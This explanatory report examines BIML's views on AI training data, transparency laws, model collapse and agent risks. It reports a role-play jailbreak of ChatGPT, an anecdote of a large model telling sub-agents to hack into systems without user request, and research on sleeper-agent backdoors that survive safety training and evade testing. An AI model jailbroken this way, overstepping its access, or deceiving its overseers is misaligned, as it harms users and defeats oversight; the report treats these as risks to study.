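McGraw and colleagues see a "very real risk" that the first companies will lock in their lead over competitors. Private companies also hold the evidence that outsiders need to check a model. McGraw and colleagues write that a model becomes more of a black box the more tightly its maker holds the data. Platform users lose out as well, because companies train on their posts with what McGraw and colleagues call coerced consent.

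The article's evidence is mostly examples. The authors don't measure how much of the web has closed or how much worse a newcomer's model is as a result. They cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues that models will use up the public supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That would make private data more valuable, but the projection doesn't show who will own it. They also acknowledge that turning a store of data into a lasting barrier may be "easier said than done".

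Newcomers have appeared. xAI fits the theory, since Elon Musk controlled both it and X, which has an enormous store of posts. McGraw told Farrow that Musk bought X, then called Twitter, for the data, but he offered no evidence about Musk's motives. DeepSeek is harder to explain, because it built competitive models without owning a large social platform. The authors suggest that developers with limited access to data can train smaller models on carefully chosen data, as in medical pathology. They also praise OLMo, a project that released its training data and tools along with its models.

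A food label would do little against data feudalism, because a newcomer would learn what data the large companies own without getting access to it. It might even speed up the closing off of data, because website owners who found their sites on the label could block further scraping or charge for it, and the richest companies could best afford to pay. BIML's wishes for disclosure and open data therefore partly conflict, and the 2024 article doesn't propose a rule that would achieve both.

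### What the law requires in December 2026

Several governments have passed laws on foundation models since BIML made its demands, but BIML seems to have published little or nothing about them. McGraw (2026) lists only one BIML report in his curriculum vitae after the *Lawfare* article, and that report, *No Security Meter for AI*, is about measurement. BIML's newsletters from March to May 2026 announce the same report and several podcast episodes, none described as being about legislation. The comparison below therefore uses what BIML asked for in 2024.

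| Law | Status | What makers must do | BIML demands it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies to new models since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 | Publish a summary of training content; give technical information to companies that build on the model | Most of the label; makers regulated directly |
| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | Publish documentation of training data in 12 categories | Much of the label |
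| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports; report serious incidents | Makers regulated directly; some accountability through fines; no label |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Makers regulated directly; some accountability through fines; no label |
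| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Makers regulated directly; outside checks; no label |

The EU comes closest to what BIML wants. The European Commission's July 2025 template requires model makers to list their main data sources, including the 10% of web domains from which they scraped the most content. The AI Act asks for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, to protect trade secrets. It also requires makers to tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they selected it. This addresses nearly the same problem BIML raises, that customers inherit decisions they can't see. Makers of free open-source models don't have to give those companies this information unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk,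 but they must still publish the summary.

California's AB 2013 is the nearest American equivalent. In a survey of state rules, Boray counts 12 categories of disclosure, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and what cleaning the developer did. The law requires only a high-level summary, so the help-desk company might learn that its model's maker used the poisoned collection but not which version. Another category, the dates when the data was collected, could help it guess the version.

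AB 2013 also doesn't follow BIML's order of priorities. It has no exemption for small companies, and it covers anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, which can include fine-tuning. If the help-desk company trained its rented model further on old tickets, it might have to publish its own documentation. This work may be harder for a small developer, which may never have kept the records, than for a large maker, which can assign a team to it.

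The other three laws apply mainly to the largest developers, but they centre on safety frameworks, in which a company describes how it will assess and limit severe dangers. SB 53, for example, addresses catastrophes that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply in full without revealing whether it trained on 4chan. Incident reports cover what went wrong after release, when it is too late to choose better data.

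Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws punish companies for breaking specific rules rather than holding them responsible for every risk they create.

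Illinois has gone further towards outside inspection. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much the audits help BIML's cause will depend on what auditors can see. The four components in the black box will stay hidden if auditors only check that a company followed its own safety framework. If they can read the training records, someone outside the company will know what the model was trained on, even if its customers don't.

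Congress has considered a rule closer to the one BIML wants. Alston & Bird's *AI Quarterly April 2026* (2026) noted a push in Congress for model transparency. In March 2026, members of both parties introduced H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require developers of large language models to disclose their training methods and evaluation procedures. McGraw says customers now have to trust the maker on both, among other subjects.

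## Which dangers of AI does BIML put first, and what does it say about existential risk?

BIML's 2024 report on language models lists 81 risks and picks out ten as the most important. The first two concern training data, and this ranking is largely why BIML cares about what goes into foundation models. Neither risk requires an attacker or involves a machine that turns against people. McGraw has said much less about machines turning against people, though some of his recent remarks about AI agents come close to that subject.

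### The top ten

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) lists recursive pollution first and data debt second. Recursive pollution happens when a model's mistakes get onto the internet and then into the training data of later models. Data debt arises because companies have trained their models on enormous datasets full of nonsense and poisoned data, much of which is difficult or impossible to remove, according to BIML's January 2024 press release.

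McGraw and Farrow discuss several of the others. Improper use means giving a language model work that has little to do with predicting words, and Farrow gave medicine as an example. Prompt manipulation means wording a request so that the model ignores its rules. When ChatGPT once refused a request from McGraw, he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and it complied. The list also includes poisoned data and data ownership. On ownership, Farrow recalled that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had extracted almost exact copies of paintings from image models, and McGraw said Carlini had done the same with text.

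BIML was also worried about the 2024 elections. McGraw told TechTarget that people needed some way to keep false output from getting "back out there into the world". He was thinking of confused voters, but the same output can also end up in training data.

### How recursive pollution works

The idea predates ChatGPT, and BIML's 2020 report lists it under raw data as "looping". The report's example is a rumour that pages translated by Google Translate had ended up in the system's own training data. In a 2023 column, reposted as CISO2CISO's *Expert Insight*, BIML retells the story and asks what will happen when AI models have written most of the text on the internet.

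A model might invent a side effect for a drug, and a health website might publish the answer. If a company then scrapes the site to train its next model, that model can learn the false claim and repeat it to more people, some of whom publish it again. McGraw compares this to the feedback that builds when a guitarist stands too close to the amplifier.

He also describes how models lose rare material even if nothing in their output is false. In his Decipher interview, he asked listeners to picture a bell curve with common material in the middle and rare material in the tails. A model tends to produce what is likely, so its output has thinner tails than the text it learned from, and a model trained on that output has even thinner tails. In medicine, he said, the tails contain the subtle points that experts argue about.

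A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a model learns a bell curve perfectly, but its output leaves out everything more than two standard deviations from the average, about 5% of cases. The next model fits a new bell curve to that output and applies the same rule to the new curve. Each round reduces the spread by 12%, so after five rounds it is 53% of the original. Cases beyond the first model's cutoff, originally about 1 in 22, are then about 1 in 7,000.

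The result depends heavily on whether the old data are kept. If each company adds the new output to everything collected before, in batches of equal size, the spread is still 84% of the original after five rounds and 79% after ten. If each batch replaces the last, the spread after ten rounds is 28%. Keeping the old data slows the loss in this example but doesn't stop it, because the errors in every batch are in the same direction.

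Random errors are easier to contain. Suppose an average estimated from the first batch has error variance *v*, and each later batch adds an independent error of the same size. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after ten batches is 10*v*. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so it adds *v*/100 to the variance. The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which never exceeds 1.65*v* however many batches there are.

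### Has it happened?

The best-known evidence comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose work McGraw recommends. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* describes their argument in *Nature* that training language models on their own data could lead to "model collapse". The models would keep working, but their answers would drift further from the original data. In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn*, co-author Nicolas Papernot makes the same point as McGraw about the tails, explaining that such models come to overrepresent probable events and underrepresent rare ones.

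However, GlobeSt's *Generative AI's Popularity Could Cause Their Data Models to Collapse* (2024) quotes the researchers as blaming "indiscriminate use of model-generated content". In one test, they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round of training, and performance fell only slightly. Companies that keep their old data and choose what to add are in a better position to avoid collapse.

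Deliberately training on machine-written data may even help. *AI Cannibalism* (2025), an essay on gwern.net, argues that training new models on the output of older ones is common and does not seem especially harmful. It compares the practice to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. Companies can also check programs and proofs, and throw out the bad ones before training. BIML's worry is most convincing for text such as medical opinion, for which nobody has a comparable check.

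In January 2024 McGraw told Decipher that without action soon there would be too much pollution to ever control. Almost three years later, much more machine-written text is online, but the leading models are far more capable than the ones he was describing. Pollution has not stopped progress, though models could still be losing rare knowledge, since a model can get better at mathematics while its prose and opinions become more uniform.

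McGraw now puts more weight on this milder harm, which BIML calls "beigeification". In a March 2026 episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he told his guest, the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron, that academics study the final collapse but give little attention to the damage that comes before it. Evron thought the problem would solve itself because, with so much money at stake, companies that ignore it will fall behind. McGraw replied that beige things have mass appeal, like television. Competition will preserve the tails only if customers notice they are missing, and most customers ask ordinary questions. Neither man offered measurements, but one could test for beigeification by checking whether successive models mention rare but correct diagnoses less often.

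McGraw's remedy is to train foundation models on data that contains no "wrongness". He acknowledged to Decipher that someone would first have to decide what is right and wrong, which he expected to involve philosophers and a lot of argument.

### Word predictors that prove theorems

McGraw's low opinion of machine-written text is consistent with his account of how language models work. In 2024 he told Farrow that they do not understand, reason or think. A model takes in some text, picks a probable next word, adds it and repeats. He said the model contains relationships between words but "no possibility of thought or concepts".

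He also dislikes terms that make models sound human. On the podcast with Evron he contrasted "hallucination" with "just plain old being wrong" and asked whether such language does the field a disservice. Evron answered that terminology in a young field is always messy and eventually converges. In a later episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw used such language himself when he talked about finding out what a model is "thinking inside or ruminating".

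McGraw is broadly right that a language model produces text piece by piece from probabilities, but this leaves open what happens inside the model before each word appears. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a model needs some way to tell which lines follow logically. McGraw told Farrow that nobody knows how these networks do what they do and that the field needs a science of representation. If so, he had little basis for ruling out that they have concepts.

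The claim about limits is now hard to defend. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. If reasoning means finding a new and valid argument, the model reasoned. The result also counts against McGraw's remark to Decipher that these systems produce "bell curve pablum", because averaging existing texts would not have produced the proof. The result does not show that the model has experiences or understands mathematics as a person does.

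In a May 2026 episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw told Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's head of security, that a model can predict the next token but "doesn't really have a hunch", and has no eureka moment in which it connects two unrelated fields. Venables was less sure, and thought that generating and scoring endless scenarios might stimulate an even better intuition.

McGraw also complains that models are confidently wrong, which is separate from whether they can reason. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the second gives two wrong answers and declines 38 times. The second is far safer to rely on, because when it can't answer correctly, it usually declines instead of giving a wrong answer. A model could prove new theorems and still often give wrong answers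 when it should decline.

### Agents as insiders

McGraw's 2026 podcasts are mostly about agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running programs or deleting emails. He told Tim Schulz, the founder of Starseer, that this software turns "a passive conversation haver into an active insider", possibly with too much privilege. He asked how to build controls that would withstand manipulation by both the user and "the untrusted model".

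Schulz thought security people had hardly explored that second danger, because they assume that the bad actors are human and the models are doing their best. He described cases in which a large model made a plan and sent smaller agents to carry it out. When an agent could not get access to something, the large model told it to hack its way in, though no user had asked for that. McGraw said he knew, and that people were still thinking about handfuls of agents when they should be imagining swarms.

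He developed this with Venables by comparing AI agents to an ant colony. Nobody can control a colony by painting a number on each ant, so engineers will have to watch what the agents do as a group. Venables expected a trillion agents to descend on a business that had offered a cheap deal by mistake, and thought something like this would happen within about 12 months. Venables also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would probably emerge from many interacting agents, but McGraw did not say whether he agreed.

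### What McGraw and BIML say about existential risk

Neither McGraw nor BIML seems to have published a full statement on superintelligence or on existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The closest is a passage in the 2023 column about a proposal by some technologists to pause AI research for a few months. The column calls the proposal "just silly" and its backers self-serving, and recommends facing the risks directly.

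In the same column, BIML welcomes language models chiefly because they might bring the world a little closer to AGI and to breakthroughs in cognitive science. It also asks what would happen if someone used AI to design a deadly new virus, and dismisses prompt filtering as a "pretend solution". So BIML had considered that people might use AI to kill on a large scale, but the column does not discuss whether an AI system might do so on its own.

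Rejecting one short pause in 2023 is not a judgement on existential risk, and it is weak evidence of what McGraw would think of a pause now. His later statements don't settle either question. "We are not anti-machine learning," he told Dark Reading in 2024, when he was calling for regulation of foundation models.

### The case for putting present failures first

Other writers have argued more fully that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate dangers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in Noema replied that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that addressing these problems would also help against the longer-term dangers. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence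 Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames present harms on reckless experiments by companies chasing superintelligence. He thinks they could avoid much of this harm by making useful products and following common-sense safety protocols.

AI companies also have an interest in dramatic claims, since a frightening model sounds powerful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers misused its Claude models and how the company stopped them. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers automated 80–90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organizations. To judge that percentage, a reader would need to know how hard the automated steps were, since even a short script that tries one known attack on thousands of addresses automates nearly all of its steps.

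McGraw mentioned "anthropic enterprise hacking" to Evron as part of a year of "grim reality", and did not dispute the company's account there. He asked whether the famous hacks of 2025 were a new kind of attack or just the old failures of insecure design happening faster. Evron saw mostly old tricks, but he also pointed out that an AI tool may not do what its user intended.

### The case that a list of risks can miss

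Safety researchers start from that mismatch. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes an AI that has acquired a harmful goal by accident, without any attack from outside. Its makers would shut it down if it revealed the goal in the laboratory, so it behaves perfectly during testing and for most of its working life, until it gets an opportunity to pursue the goal.

Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this story in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave badly when a certain trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. One of the methods was adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger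 explains that the model learned to behave well on the red team's examples but misbehaved just as often when the real trigger appeared.

The experiment shows that developers could fail to remove a hidden goal from a model and wrongly believe they had succeeded. It can't show that a model would develop such a goal by accident, because the researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves. A security engineer could reasonably see the experiment as a study of sabotage. BIML already covers that danger, since its 2020 list includes reused models that contain hidden behaviour.

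BIML's method can partly handle accidental goals as well. Its definition of risk doesn't require an attacker, so it can cover a classifier that learned from its examples to detect snow instead of huskies. But that classifier made the same mistakes whether or not anyone was testing it. A capable agent with a wrong goal might behave differently under observation, or look for a way around the controls engineers added after reading BIML's list. An analyst who goes through a system component by component could miss this by assuming that the model will keep to its role in the diagram. McGraw drops that assumption with his phrase "the untrusted model", but he has not said how far he would take the idea.

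Both camps agree that good behaviour in tests does not prove a system is safe. Some of BIML's remedies work against either kind of danger. A help-desk assistant that can't issue refunds can't give money away, whether a customer has tricked it or its training has gone wrong. That protection weakens as companies give agents broader powers. An agent that writes and installs its own software may be able to change the program that was supposed to check it.
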